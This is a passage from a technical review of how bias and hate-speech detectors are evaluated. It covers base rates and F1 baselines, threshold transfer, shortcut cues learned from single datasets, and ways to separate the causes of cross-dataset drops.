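Fine-tuned classifiers have a further problem because they were trained on the same pool. Every SBIC text in that pool is biased, so a classifier could learn to flag anything that resembles SBIC's style of joke. DeBERTa-v2-XL, one of the fine-tuned encoders, scores above 0.99 on SBIC. Because the test has no inoffensive SBIC posts, nobody can tell how much of that score comes from recognising the source rather than bias.

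### What flagging everything scores

The same constant answer does well on any dataset where most texts are biased. Let $p$ be the base rate. A program that flags everything finds all the biased texts, so its recall is 1. A share $p$ of the texts it flags are biased, so its precision is $p$. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

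At a base rate of 10% this is 0.18, at 50% it is 0.67, and at 100% it is 1.

Majumdar and colleagues describe their collection as around 70% biased. The exact base rate of the test part follows from the results they published, although the calculation below is not theirs. F1 depends on recall $R$, the false positive rate $f$ and the base rate, so anyone who knows F1, $R$ and $f$ can solve for $p$:

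$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{F_1 \times f}{2R - F_1(1+R)}$$

For Llama-3.1-70B with no examples retrieved from the training data, F1 is 0.834, the false positive rate is 0.527 and the false negative rate is 0.153, so recall is 0.847. The right-hand side is then about 2.87, and $p$, the biased share of the test set, is about 0.74. The scores of the other four prompted models give the same $p$ to two decimal places. The biased share may have risen from 70% because the researchers removed near-duplicates from the test set, if a larger share of those were unbiased.

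At a base rate of 0.74, labeling every example as biased gives an F1 of 0.85. All five prompted models score lower than that in the zero-shot setting. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Detector (zero-shot) | F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
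| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Of 1,000 test texts, about 742 would be biased and 258 unbiased. Llama-3.1-70B would flag 628 of the biased texts and 136 of the unbiased ones. Flagging every text would catch the other 114 biased texts but add 122 false alarms, and F1 would rise.

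Llama-3.1-70B is still some help to a person auditing a corpus, because it passes almost half of the unbiased texts, while flagging every text passes none. F1 is a poor measure of this difference at this base rate. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by flagging everything, whatever the base rate. An F1 of 0.84 therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from flagging everything. Both groups of models beat that baseline: the four general-purpose models reach 0.87 to 0.89 with retrieved examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuned classifiers score between 0.89 and 0.94.

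### The same detector at other base rates

Base rates also get in the way when researchers compare scores between datasets. Suppose a detector always finds 75% of the biased texts and always flags 12.5% of the unbiased ones. Only the mix of texts changes in this table:

| Base rate | F1 of flagging everything | Detector's F1 | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
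| 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 6% | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 74% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

If half the texts in this detector's original dataset were biased, but only 6% of those in the new one were, its F1 would be half as high on the new dataset, although its false positive and false negative rates were the same on both. A reader could mistake that drop for a failure to carry over.

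The lowest base rate in the table is realistic. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled from all tweets posted on one day in September 2022, taking 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries, and had three annotators label every tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful. *NaijaHate* (2024) gives a rate of 0.16% for Nigerian Twitter, compared with 31% in English hate speech datasets.

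Tonneau and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. The mean was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on their random tweets. They conclude that academic datasets greatly overestimate how well detectors work in practice. That is right for someone moderating Twitter, because most flagged tweets would be false alarms. But the lower score doesn't show that the detectors rank tweets less well than academic texts, because average precision also depends on the base rate, which is roughly what random ordering would score. The prompted model Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% on the English academic data, not far above the base rate of 31%. On random English tweets it scored 4.6%, several times what chance would give at the average base rate.

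Part of the problem is that detectors do mistake offensive tweets for hateful ones. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country rated most hateful, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. Ordinary Twitter has many more offensive tweets than hateful ones, so this mistake hurts performance more there than in a dataset with a balanced mix of the two.

### Which measures hold up

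The false positive rate and the false negative rate are each calculated within a single class, so changing the mix of classes doesn't affect them. In *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019), deleting a random half of the positive examples lowers precision but doesn't change recall or the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is also unaffected by the mix, because it is the average of recall and the share of unbiased texts that the detector labels as unbiased. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) calls it macro recall and finds that, of the common measures examined, only this one and its close variants are unaffected by base rates. A detector that gives every text the same label has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

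Matthews correlation is often recommended for unbalanced data. It uses all four counts, with $TP$ and $FP$ for texts flagged correctly and wrongly, and $TN$ and $FN$ for texts passed correctly and wrongly:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Matthews correlation runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0. If a detector gives every text the same label, both products in the numerator are zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention. A detector that flags everything therefore scores no better than random guessing. But as Opitz points out, Matthews correlation still varies with the base rate. In the table above, it ranges from 0.16 to 0.63 for the same detector. Macro-F1 also varies, despite its reputation for treating classes equally.

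Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness. At a base rate of 0.7%, the detector in the table still scores 0.81, although only 4% of the texts it flags are biased. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) makes this objection and prefers Matthews correlation, which is high only if all four counts in the confusion matrix are good. Balanced accuracy also weighs both kinds of error equally, which may not suit the user. Llama Guard has the highest balanced accuracy of the zero-shot models in the benchmark, yet it misses 44% of the biased texts.

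The most useful thing to publish is therefore the pair of error rates, because readers can work out the rest for whatever base rate they expect. *Steering LLMs?* does this for F1, in an appendix to *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that fixes the base rate at a chosen value $\pi_0$. With recall $R$ and false positive rate $f$, its formula simplifies to

$$F_1(\pi_0) = \frac{2R}{1 + R + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0} f}$$

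At $\pi_0 = 0.5$, the four general-purpose models in the zero-shot table would have F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.71, just above the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging everything. Llama Guard would get 0.64. Fixing the base rate makes scores comparable between datasets, but F1 still favors detectors that flag a lot.

All of these corrections assume that the datasets contain the same kinds of biased and unbiased texts, only in different proportions. That assumption is weak when the datasets come from different sources. For example, there is no reason to expect a detector to raise false alarms at the same rate on BABE's neutral news sentences and on RedditBias's unbiased comments. If the error rates differ after such a correction, the base rate cannot be the cause, and researchers have to look at the texts and the labels.

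### Why a threshold tuned on one dataset misfires on another

Developers of a fine-tuned classifier often pick the threshold that scores best on held-out data from the dataset it was trained on. Powers and colleagues, for example, used part of GUS to tune a separate threshold for each of their word tags.

The best threshold on one dataset is usually wrong for another. Lipton and colleagues showed that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach. A classifier that can reach an F1 of 0.90 on the dataset it was trained on should therefore flag texts with a probability of 0.45 or more. If it can reach only 0.40 on a harder dataset, the best threshold there is 0.20. A sentence with a probability of 0.30 would then be flagged only on the harder dataset.

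A classifier's probabilities reflect the share of biased texts in its training data, so they become inaccurate on a dataset where that share is different. Suppose half the training texts were biased, and the classifier gives a new sentence a 0.5 probability of being biased. The sentence's wording is then equally typical of biased and unbiased texts, so it isn't evidence either way. In a dataset where 5% of texts are biased, the correct probability for that sentence is 0.05. To flag only texts that are more likely biased than not, the user would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95.

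This kind of error is fairly easy to fix. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains that changing the class ratio in training shifts the threshold but doesn't change the order in which the classifier ranks texts. A modest number of labelled texts from the new dataset, or a good estimate of its base rate, is enough to choose a new threshold. However, changing the threshold can't fix a difference in definition. If a classifier trained on BABE ranks a sneering remark about a senator above a calmly worded stereotype, any threshold that flags the stereotype will also flag the remark, which is an error on a dataset of stereotypes.

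Prompted models often have no threshold to move, since they reply in words. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of moderation models with almost the same name as the multilingual tool, reports recall and the false positive rate beside F1. It leaves out measures that need a score for each text because several commercial detectors do not provide one. When a prompted model gives no score, the nearest thing to a threshold is the wording of its prompt. Majumdar and colleagues warn the models twice, in capitals, not to choose the "unbiased" category if any other applies. These warnings may have made the models flag more texts, and a milder prompt might have produced fewer false alarms and more misses.

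Few pairs of published bias detection results would meet the rule for comparing scores in Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards*. Under this rule, two scores are comparable only if they have the same dataset version, label conversion, metric, way of setting the threshold and testing software. Mozilla.ai maintains a library of moderation models, and its software blocks comparisons between scores that differ in any of these.

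### Two tests of GUS against BABE

Powers and colleagues compared GUS with BABE in two ways that avoid some of these problems and raise others. Their detector, GUS-Net, is a BERT model fine-tuned to predict GUS's three word tags, whereas BABE has only one label for biased words.

The first test ran GUS-Net on BABE without further training. For each sentence, the researchers calculated two densities by dividing the number of words BABE's annotators had marked, and the number GUS-Net tagged, by the sentence's length. They grouped the sentences by how many tags GUS-Net had predicted and took the minimum within each group. The two densities correlated at $r = 0.42$, or 0.39 using ranks. Powers and colleagues read this as evidence that GUS-Net has learned a notion of bias that carries over to news.

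The correlation suggests some overlap between the two annotation schemes, and it needs no threshold for calling a sentence biased. But it is modest, with one density accounting for about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in the other. Taking minimums means that the figure describes selected values, not BABE's sentences in general. Both densities are also divided by sentence length, so a few very short sentences could raise both even if the marks were unrelated. The correlation could still be 0.42 if GUS-Net tagged three times as many words as the annotators did, or entirely different words.

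The second test went in the other direction. The researchers replaced BABE's labels with tags from the procedure they had used for GUS, trained the same model on the retagged sentences and tested it on GUS. Macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.05, with precision of 0.02 and recall of 0.22.

BABE's definition of bias did not contribute to this very poor transfer from BABE to GUS, because the new labels followed GUS's definitions. The datasets differed mainly in their text, since GUS contains short sentences that a language model wrote about social groups, while BABE contains news sentences about politics. Powers and colleagues partly attribute the result to BABE's smaller size, but their own comparison lists both datasets at about 3,700 sentences. Their other explanation, that news covers too narrow a range, is more plausible, because news sentences probably contain few generalisations about groups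 for the model to learn from.

Even that doesn't fully explain a score of 0.05. The macro-F1 averages four classes, the three tags and "neutral", and most words in GUS are neutral. Even if only half were, a program that labeled every word neutral would have an F1 of 0.67 on that class and 0 on the other three, for an average of 0.17. The model trained on BABE did worse than that. A model that had learned too little should tag too few words and score near 0.17. The precision of 0.02 and recall of 0.22 are better explained by a model that puts one rare tag on nearly every word, or by a fault in how the labels were matched to the words, than by weak transfer.

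Neither test measures whether GUS-Net can tell BABE's biased sentences from its unbiased ones. The researchers could have measured this by counting a sentence as flagged whenever GUS-Net tagged a word in it, then reporting the false positive and false negative rates against BABE's annotator labels.

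## What a fine-tuned classifier learns from one dataset

Fine-tuning trains a classifier to match the annotators' labels. If a word, topic or writing style tends to accompany the label "biased" in the training data, the classifier can lower its loss by relying on that cue instead of recognising bias. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the labels in one dataset but has little to do with the task itself.

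### What a cue is worth

Suppose half of the training texts are biased, and a certain group's name appears in 60% of the biased texts and 10% of the unbiased ones. A classifier with no information about a text can do no better than give "biased" a probability of 0.5, for a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. But 86% of the texts with the name are biased, compared with 31% of the texts without it. A classifier that outputs one of those two probabilities, depending on whether the name appears, has a loss of 0.54 and labels 75% of the texts correctly, although it ignores everything the texts say about the group.

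Because the home test set is usually a random part of the same texts, the name is about as common in each class there as it was in training, and the classifier scores 75% again. Only a dataset with a different pattern exposes the problem:

| Test data | Biased texts with the name | Unbiased texts with the name | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home test set | 60% | 10% | 75% | 0.54 |
| Name equally common in both classes | 35% | 35% | 50% | 0.87 |
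| Pattern reversed | 10% | 60% | 25% | 1.20 |

When the name is equally common in both classes, the classifier does no better than chance. Its loss is higher than 0.69, the loss from giving each class a probability of 0.5, because it still makes confident predictions. It does worse than chance if the pattern reverses.

### Hate speech researchers met the problem first

*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews studies that tested hate speech classifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on one set of tweets and tested them on others, and macro-F1 fell by more than 0.30. Arango and colleagues (2020) found drops of about the same size for two classifiers that researchers then considered the best available. Fine-tuned BERT did slightly better in a comparison by Swamy and colleagues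 (2019), losing between 0.02 and 0.30 depending on the datasets.

The review also names some of the cues. In a dataset of tweets that Waseem and Hovy (2016) labelled for racism and sexism, two users wrote 65% of the hate speech. Their tweets were in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could raise its score on this dataset by learning how those two people write. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) found that "football" and "announcer" were among the words most closely tied to hate speech in the same dataset. Other classifiers wrongly flagged text containing neutral words such as "gay" and "woman", or flagged posts in African-American English more often than posts in "white" English.

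Some of the high scores that classifiers got on their own datasets came from mistakes in testing. Arango and colleagues found that the developers of one of two classifiers had used the test texts to build its features. The developers of the other had duplicated some examples before dividing the data, which can put copies of the same tweet in both the training and test sets.

These drops come partly from shortcuts and partly from differences in how the datasets define hate speech. Waseem and Hovy's guidelines count the use of a racist or sexist slur as hate speech, whereas Davidson and colleagues (2017) told annotators that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. Yin and Zubiaga conclude that datasets with such different definitions represent different tasks.

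### The unbiased examples matter as much as the biased ones

A classifier learns what separates the texts labelled biased from the texts labelled unbiased. Changing only the unbiased texts therefore produces a different detector. With unlimited training data, the classifier with the lowest possible loss would give a text $x$ these odds of being biased:

$$\frac{P(\text{biased}\mid x)}{P(\text{unbiased}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

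Here $\pi$ is the share of training texts labeled biased, $f_1(x)$ is how common texts like $x$ are among the biased training texts, and $f_0(x)$ is how common they are among the unbiased ones. A harmless text gets high odds of being biased whenever it resembles the biased examples more than the unbiased ones. If a text resembles neither, the training data don't determine the ratio, and the classification is close to arbitrary.

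If the unrelated texts in StereoSet are a classifier's only neutral examples, it can pick them out by checking whether a text makes sense as a statement about people, without learning that most sensible statements about people are not stereotypes. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kazi, 2024) gives an example in which "Hispanic people are very diverse" is followed by the unrelated sentence "It's a highly convoluted game for football to play."

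In *Towards Auditing Large Language Models*, Wu, Bulathwela and Koshiyama (2023) trained a detector on data of this kind. They merged StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs into the Multi-Grain Stereotype Dataset (MGSD), which has 52,751 texts labelled "stereotype", "anti-stereotype" or "unrelated". They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict both the label and the type of stereotype (race, religion, profession or gender).

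The detector showed few problems when tested on texts from its own dataset. Wu and colleagues trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the other 20%, with the same mix of stereotype types in both parts. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.09 for random labels. A logistic regression on weighted word counts, which ignores word order, scored 0.49, so the words in a text help considerably in predicting its label even without their context. Some of this predictive value is legitimate, since a word like "mosque" is a fair sign that a text concerns religion.

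Wu and colleagues also checked the detector with three tools for explaining a model's predictions. For "The baby loved the presence of the caring mommy", all three highlighted words such as "caring" and "mommy", which the researchers took as confirmation that the detector relies on the right words. But the tools only measure which words influenced the prediction for that sentence, so they can't establish whether the same words would make the detector flag a harmless sentence.

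### The StereoDetect test

Shejole and Bhattacharyya tested this detector on StereoDetect, the dataset they built around their own definitions. They also tested a detector by King and colleagues (2024), who made EMGSD by adding stereotypes about nationalities and LGBTQ+ people to MGSD. The StereoDetect test set has 1,850 sentences: 376 stereotypes, 408 anti-stereotypes, 372 statements of "bias", and 694 neutral sentences. About half of the neutral sentences mention a social group, and the others are remarks like "My dog is small."

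| Detector | Macro-F1 | F1 on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | – | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned on MGSD | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on EMGSD | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on StereoDetect | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on StereoDetect | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned on StereoDetect | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, zero-shot | 0.45 | 0.55 |
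| Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, six examples | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The score for flagging everything follows from the 20% base rate of stereotypes. The two older detectors scored only modestly higher. Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned on StereoDetect's own training set, scored far higher.

The published scores are enough to work out the EMGSD detector's errors. It has two labels, so a macro-F1 of 0.63 and a stereotype F1 of 0.50 imply an F1 of 0.76 on all other sentences. With 376 stereotypes and 1,474 other sentences, only one set of error counts fits both scores. The detector found about 293 of the stereotypes (78%) but also flagged about 514 of the other sentences (35%). Its main fault was false alarms, as one would expect from a detector trained on few ordinary sentences about people.

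The two older detectors, MGSD and EMGSD, both label "Humans eat food" and "Man went to the mosque" as stereotypes. They also label "Not all Muslims are violent" as a stereotype, although it rejects one. The MGSD detector labels "Hello, my dog is cute." as a gender stereotype. Shejole and Bhattacharyya published a list of seven sentences on which the MGSD detector is wrong every time, the EMGSD detector is right on three, and their own model is right on six. They chose the sentences themselves, so the counts don't estimate error rates, but a useful detector should not fail on sentences this simple.

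False alarms of this kind also affect audits of language models. Wu and colleagues used their detector to score text by GPT models, giving each passage the highest stereotype probability of any of its sentences. GPT-2 averaged 0.80 and GPT-4 0.67. A detector that flags plain statements about people will raise these scores for any model, and longer passages give it more chances to do so. The drop from GPT-2 to GPT-4 may be real, but the 0.67 average is a poor measure of how often GPT-4 writes stereotypes.

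### How far to trust the comparison

Shejole and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that their model had an advantage, because they built the dataset and trained the model on its training split. The macro-F1 scores also average over different sets of labels. Shejole and Bhattacharyya reduced their labels to three for the MGSD detector and two for the EMGSD detector, but apparently scored their own model on all five. F1 on the stereotype label is therefore a better comparison. The MGSD detector scored 0.43, the EMGSD detector 0.50, and their own model 0.90.

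Part of the remaining gap comes from differences in definitions. StereoDetect's "bias" class includes remarks about individuals, such as one about a psychologist who sits in a big chair and shows no emotion. These remarks come from StereoSet's stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. MGSD and EMGSD label many such remarks as stereotypes, but Shejole and Bhattacharyya counted them all as non-stereotypes for this comparison. But even if the EMGSD detector flagged all 372 "bias" sentences as stereotypes, at least 142 of its false alarms must have come from neutral sentences or anti-stereotypes.

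StereoDetect contains reworded StereoSet sentences, and both older detectors were trained on data from StereoSet. This overlap should have helped them recognise the stereotypes, but the neutral sentences differed more from their training data.

The within-dataset score of 0.95 on StereoDetect is as suspect as MGSD's 0.76. StereoDetect's neutral sentences about groups are based on Wikipedia, while most of its stereotypes come from crowdworkers, so a classifier can tell many of them apart by style. If the macro-F1 covers five labels, BERT-large must average about 0.96 on the neutral and "bias" classes, but it reaches only 0.58 on stereotypes.

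Sentiment is another possible shortcut. For sexual orientation, Gemma-2-9B reaches an F1 of 1.00 on both stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. Shejole and Bhattacharyya point out that in this part of the data the stereotypes are negative and the anti-stereotypes, which GPT-4o wrote, are positive. A classifier that only distinguished insults from praise would score just as well there, but it would fail on "Asians are good at math", which is a flattering stereotype.

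Their own model does label that sentence correctly, although StereoDetect's training set contains no sentences about Asians as a group. This is encouraging, but it counts somewhat against their argument that a detector can't recognise stereotypes about groups absent from its training data. The encoder or language model may already have learned common stereotypes in pre-training. One sentence isn't enough to settle this, and the main test can't settle it either, because it covers the same groups as the training data.

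The prompted models received the definitions in words. Their macro-F1 ranged from 0.28 to 0.55 across zero-shot prompts, prompts with six examples and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On stereotypes alone, Llama and Gemma did slightly better than the two older detectors. The prompted models did worst on anti-stereotypes. For example, Llama classified "Politicians are polite" as a neutral statement. These models are small, with seven to nine billion weights, and the zero-shot prompt as printed defines a stereotype as a belief "prevalent in science", presumably a slip for "society". The scores are therefore weak evidence about what larger models can do with a careful prompt.

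### Training on machine-written text

Language models can write labelled examples cheaply, but a classifier may learn to use their style as a cue. In *Investigating transformer models for textual bias detection*, Donald, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) wanted to find biased comments in the documentation that developers publish with AI models and datasets. They had no suitable training data, so they asked ChatGPT for 100 comments on each of two subjects, half of them biased. Four encoders fine-tuned on these comments were 91% to 100% accurate on text from the same source.

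The researchers then collected real comments from the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Accuracy on these comments fell to between 52% and 65%. Donald and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's comments contain regular patterns and stock expressions of bias that encoders pick up easily.

The drop is large, but the test set of real comments has only 69 sentences. Because 41 of them are biased, a program that always answered "biased" would score 59%, and the set is too small to show that any of the four classifiers beats that. The abstract describes this test as "zero-shot", meaning that the classifiers had not trained on the real comments, not that they were prompted.

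Donald and colleagues next added 80% of the real comments to the training data and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose to between 71% and 93%. These figures match 10 to 13 correct answers out of 14, so one sentence changes the score by about seven percentage points. Adding target data probably helped, but the test set is too small to show how much or to rank the four encoders.

The labels are also uncertain. The paper reports a kappa of 0.94 between two annotators (kappa, like alpha, measures agreement corrected for chance), but it also reports that they disagreed on 17 sentences. If they labelled all 69 sentences, these figures can't both be right, because disagreement on a quarter of them would put kappa far below 0.94.

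One side result fits the idea that a classifier can learn the wrong cues from its training data. Most of the encoders were trained on BABE and then on the synthetic comments, but training on BABE first made RoBERTa's final results worse, so the researchers skipped that step for RoBERTa. BABE's annotators marked slanted wording in political news, which may be poor preparation for judging technical documentation.

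### Reversing the cue on purpose

The tests described so far changed the texts, the labels and the possible cues all at once. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, ran a more controlled test. Their detectors examine the decisions of AI judges, which are language models that compare or grade answers. "Bias" here means an error in the judge's evaluation, such as preferring an answer because it is longer, rather than prejudice or slant in a text.

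To create such errors, the researchers took maths questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. They cut the correct answer down to the bare result, about 2 tokens (words or word pieces), and left the incorrect one at about 139. If a judge chose correctly before the cut but wrongly after it, they labelled the second decision biased. They did something similar with other cues, for example by adding a false claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

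Yang and colleagues trained detectors in two ways. One version learned only to predict the labels, through a classification head. The other learned to write an analysis before giving its verdict, from examples written by a stronger model. The researchers kept only the examples whose verdict matched the correct label.

The detector trained on labels alone was highly accurate on the original test set. But the shorter answer was always correct in that data, so a detector could find biased decisions by checking whether the judge had picked the longer one. When Yang and colleagues built a set in which the longer answer was always correct, this detector's accuracy fell to zero. It also consistently misclassified decisions in a similar set where the majority opinion was always right. The detector that wrote an analysis remained accurate on both new sets.

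An accuracy of zero is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than an accuracy of 50% would be. A detector that had learned nothing useful would still get some answers right by chance, so this one must have been following a cue that now pointed to the wrong answer every time.

The experiment provides less clear evidence about the remedy. The two versions differed in output format as well as training targets, and each written analysis gave the model hundreds of tokens to learn from, while a label gave it one. Training on explanations may discourage shortcuts, or the extra training signal may explain most of the improvement. Some evidence suggests that the detectors that write analyses learned more than the maths format. After training on long and short maths answers, the 14-billion-parameter detector helped an AI judge improve its accuracy on factual questions from 0.71 to 0.88.

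The same thing can happen to a detector of social bias without anyone building a reversed dataset. A group's name can be a sign of abuse on a hate forum but of neutral text in an encyclopaedia. A classifier trained on the forum will then be wrong most often on harmless text about that group.

### When classifiers do carry over

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still treat poor transfer as an open problem. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) assumes that hate speech classifiers may learn shortcuts specific to a dataset, and examines how many human labels from the new dataset are needed to correct them. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) measures the loss when a detector trained on English tweets is applied to a dataset in English, French and Arabic. It also argues that prompting does not remove the gap, citing a study of 16 datasets in which fine-tuned encoders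 beat prompted models on most tasks. That result is a reason to keep fine-tuning where labelled data exist, but it doesn't show that prompted models lose accuracy between datasets.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the datasets involved. In a test by Wiegand and colleagues, described by Yin and Zubiaga, classifiers trained on one of three collections of abusive text reached F1 scores above 0.70 on the other two, while pairings with datasets outside the group reached about 0.60 or less. Wiegand and colleagues credited the three collections' larger share of explicit abuse and less selective sampling. Swamy and colleagues found that BERT classifiers carried over well between two datasets whose makers had used similar search terms. Caselli and colleagues (2020) found a case in which a BERT model trained on their own dataset beat one trained on the target dataset, and attributed this to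 better annotation and more data.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are another fairly similar pair, since American crowdworkers wrote stereotypes for both. Kazi fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on each dataset and tested it on the other. The model had to pick the stereotype from two or three lettered options. On StereoSet, it picked correctly in these shares of cases:

| Type of stereotype | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on CrowS-Pairs | Fine-tuned on StereoSet |
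|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Race | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Profession | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Religion | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Training on CrowS-Pairs helped with three of the four types of stereotype in StereoSet. For race, it helped almost as much as training on StereoSet itself, but on average it gave only about a quarter of the improvement that training on StereoSet did. Training on StereoSet raised the average score over nine types of stereotype in CrowS-Pairs from 0.71 to 0.77.

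These gains are modest, and the experiment is easier than real detection. One of the options is always a stereotype, so the experiment can't test for false alarms on harmless text, which were the main fault of the MGSD and EMGSD detectors. The training sets were very small, with 20 examples per type from StereoSet and 8 from CrowS-Pairs. When Kazi trained on paraphrased StereoSet examples instead, the average on CrowS-Pairs dropped to 0.41, below the 0.50 expected from guessing between two options. A change that large suggests the results are unstable.

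With the right training dataset, ordinary fine-tuning can outperform more elaborate methods. *xList-Hate* (2026) compares it with a checklist-based method. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random hateful text above a random harmless one, so differences in base rate and threshold don't distort the comparison. Models fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech did better overall than the checklist method, both on that dataset and on others, although the advantage shrank for larger models. When the training data was HateXplain, the checklist method did better on other datasets for four models, including Mistral-24B and Gemma3-27B. The fine-tuning procedure was the same in both cases, so much of the difference must come from what the models learn from each dataset.

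Some reports of successful transfer give scores too high to rely on. *LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports F1 scores between 0.95 and 1.00 for hate speech classifiers tested on datasets other than the one that supplied their labels. One of those test sets has 1,617 hateful tweets among 89,236, and the best score on it is 0.993. If that is the F1 for hateful tweets, the classifier disagreed with the annotators on at most 23 tweets, far fewer than annotators usually disagree on with each other. If it is an average weighted by class size, a program that never flagged anything would score 0.97.

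Nasir and colleagues report that they could not reproduce their own results three months later and that reviewers worried about overlap between training and test texts. Some of their language models had also been trained on 1,000 examples from each of the nine datasets before the supposedly cross-dataset test.

Larger pre-trained models are a more credible reason to expect classifiers to carry over between datasets. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested models that turn a whole text into one vector. After training on a dataset of implicit hate, nearly all of them beat earlier work on other datasets, and larger models carried over better. With its weights frozen and only a classification head trained, the large model NV-Embed did better on other datasets than the smaller E5 did with full fine-tuning. Freezing may explain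 part of this advantage, because a frozen model has fewer ways to adapt to one dataset's quirks. But NV-Embed is also much larger than E5, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and freezing.

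## Separating the causes of the drop on a new dataset

Developers need to know why a detector scores lower on a new dataset, because the fix depends on the cause. Training on more varied texts can help a classifier whose training data didn't cover the new dataset's topics, but it does little if the classifier has learned a different definition of bias.

### Texts, base rates and labelling rules

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its label, with $y = 1$ for "biased". How often each pairing of text and label occurs in a dataset depends on two things:

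$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is the probability of drawing text $x$ from the dataset, so it reflects the dataset's topics, sources and style. $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the dataset's annotators label that text $y$, so it represents their labelling rule. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) calls a change in $P(x)$ a covariate shift and a change in $P(y \mid x)$ an outcome shift, and writes the change in a model's average error as the sum of their effects.

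Datasets can also differ in their base rate, $P(y = 1)$, but this overlaps with the other two differences because it follows from them:

$$P(y=1) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(y=1 \mid x)$$

A new labelling rule can change the base rate even if the texts stay the same. About 6% of BASIL's sentences are biased if only lexical bias counts, and 20% if informational bias counts as well. The base rate can also change under a fixed rule if the texts change, for example when a researcher deletes half of the biased texts. This deletion also lowers $P(y \mid x)$ for kinds of text that annotators label inconsistently, because it removes only examples labelled biased. The base rate still needs to be treated separately, because it changes F1 even when a detector's error rates stay the same.

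A labelling rule can change even within one dataset. HatEval is a set of tweets labelled for hate against women and immigrants. *Self-Train, Then Buy* cites Atapattu and colleagues (2020), who found that tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labelled "hate speech" at different rates in HatEval's official training and test sets.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to measure the causes. Let $P$ be the training dataset and $Q$ the new one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected error on text $x$ under each dataset's labels. They add a third distribution, $S$, made up of the kinds of text that are common in both datasets. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

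$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{shared texts are harder}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{labels differ}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar texts}}$$

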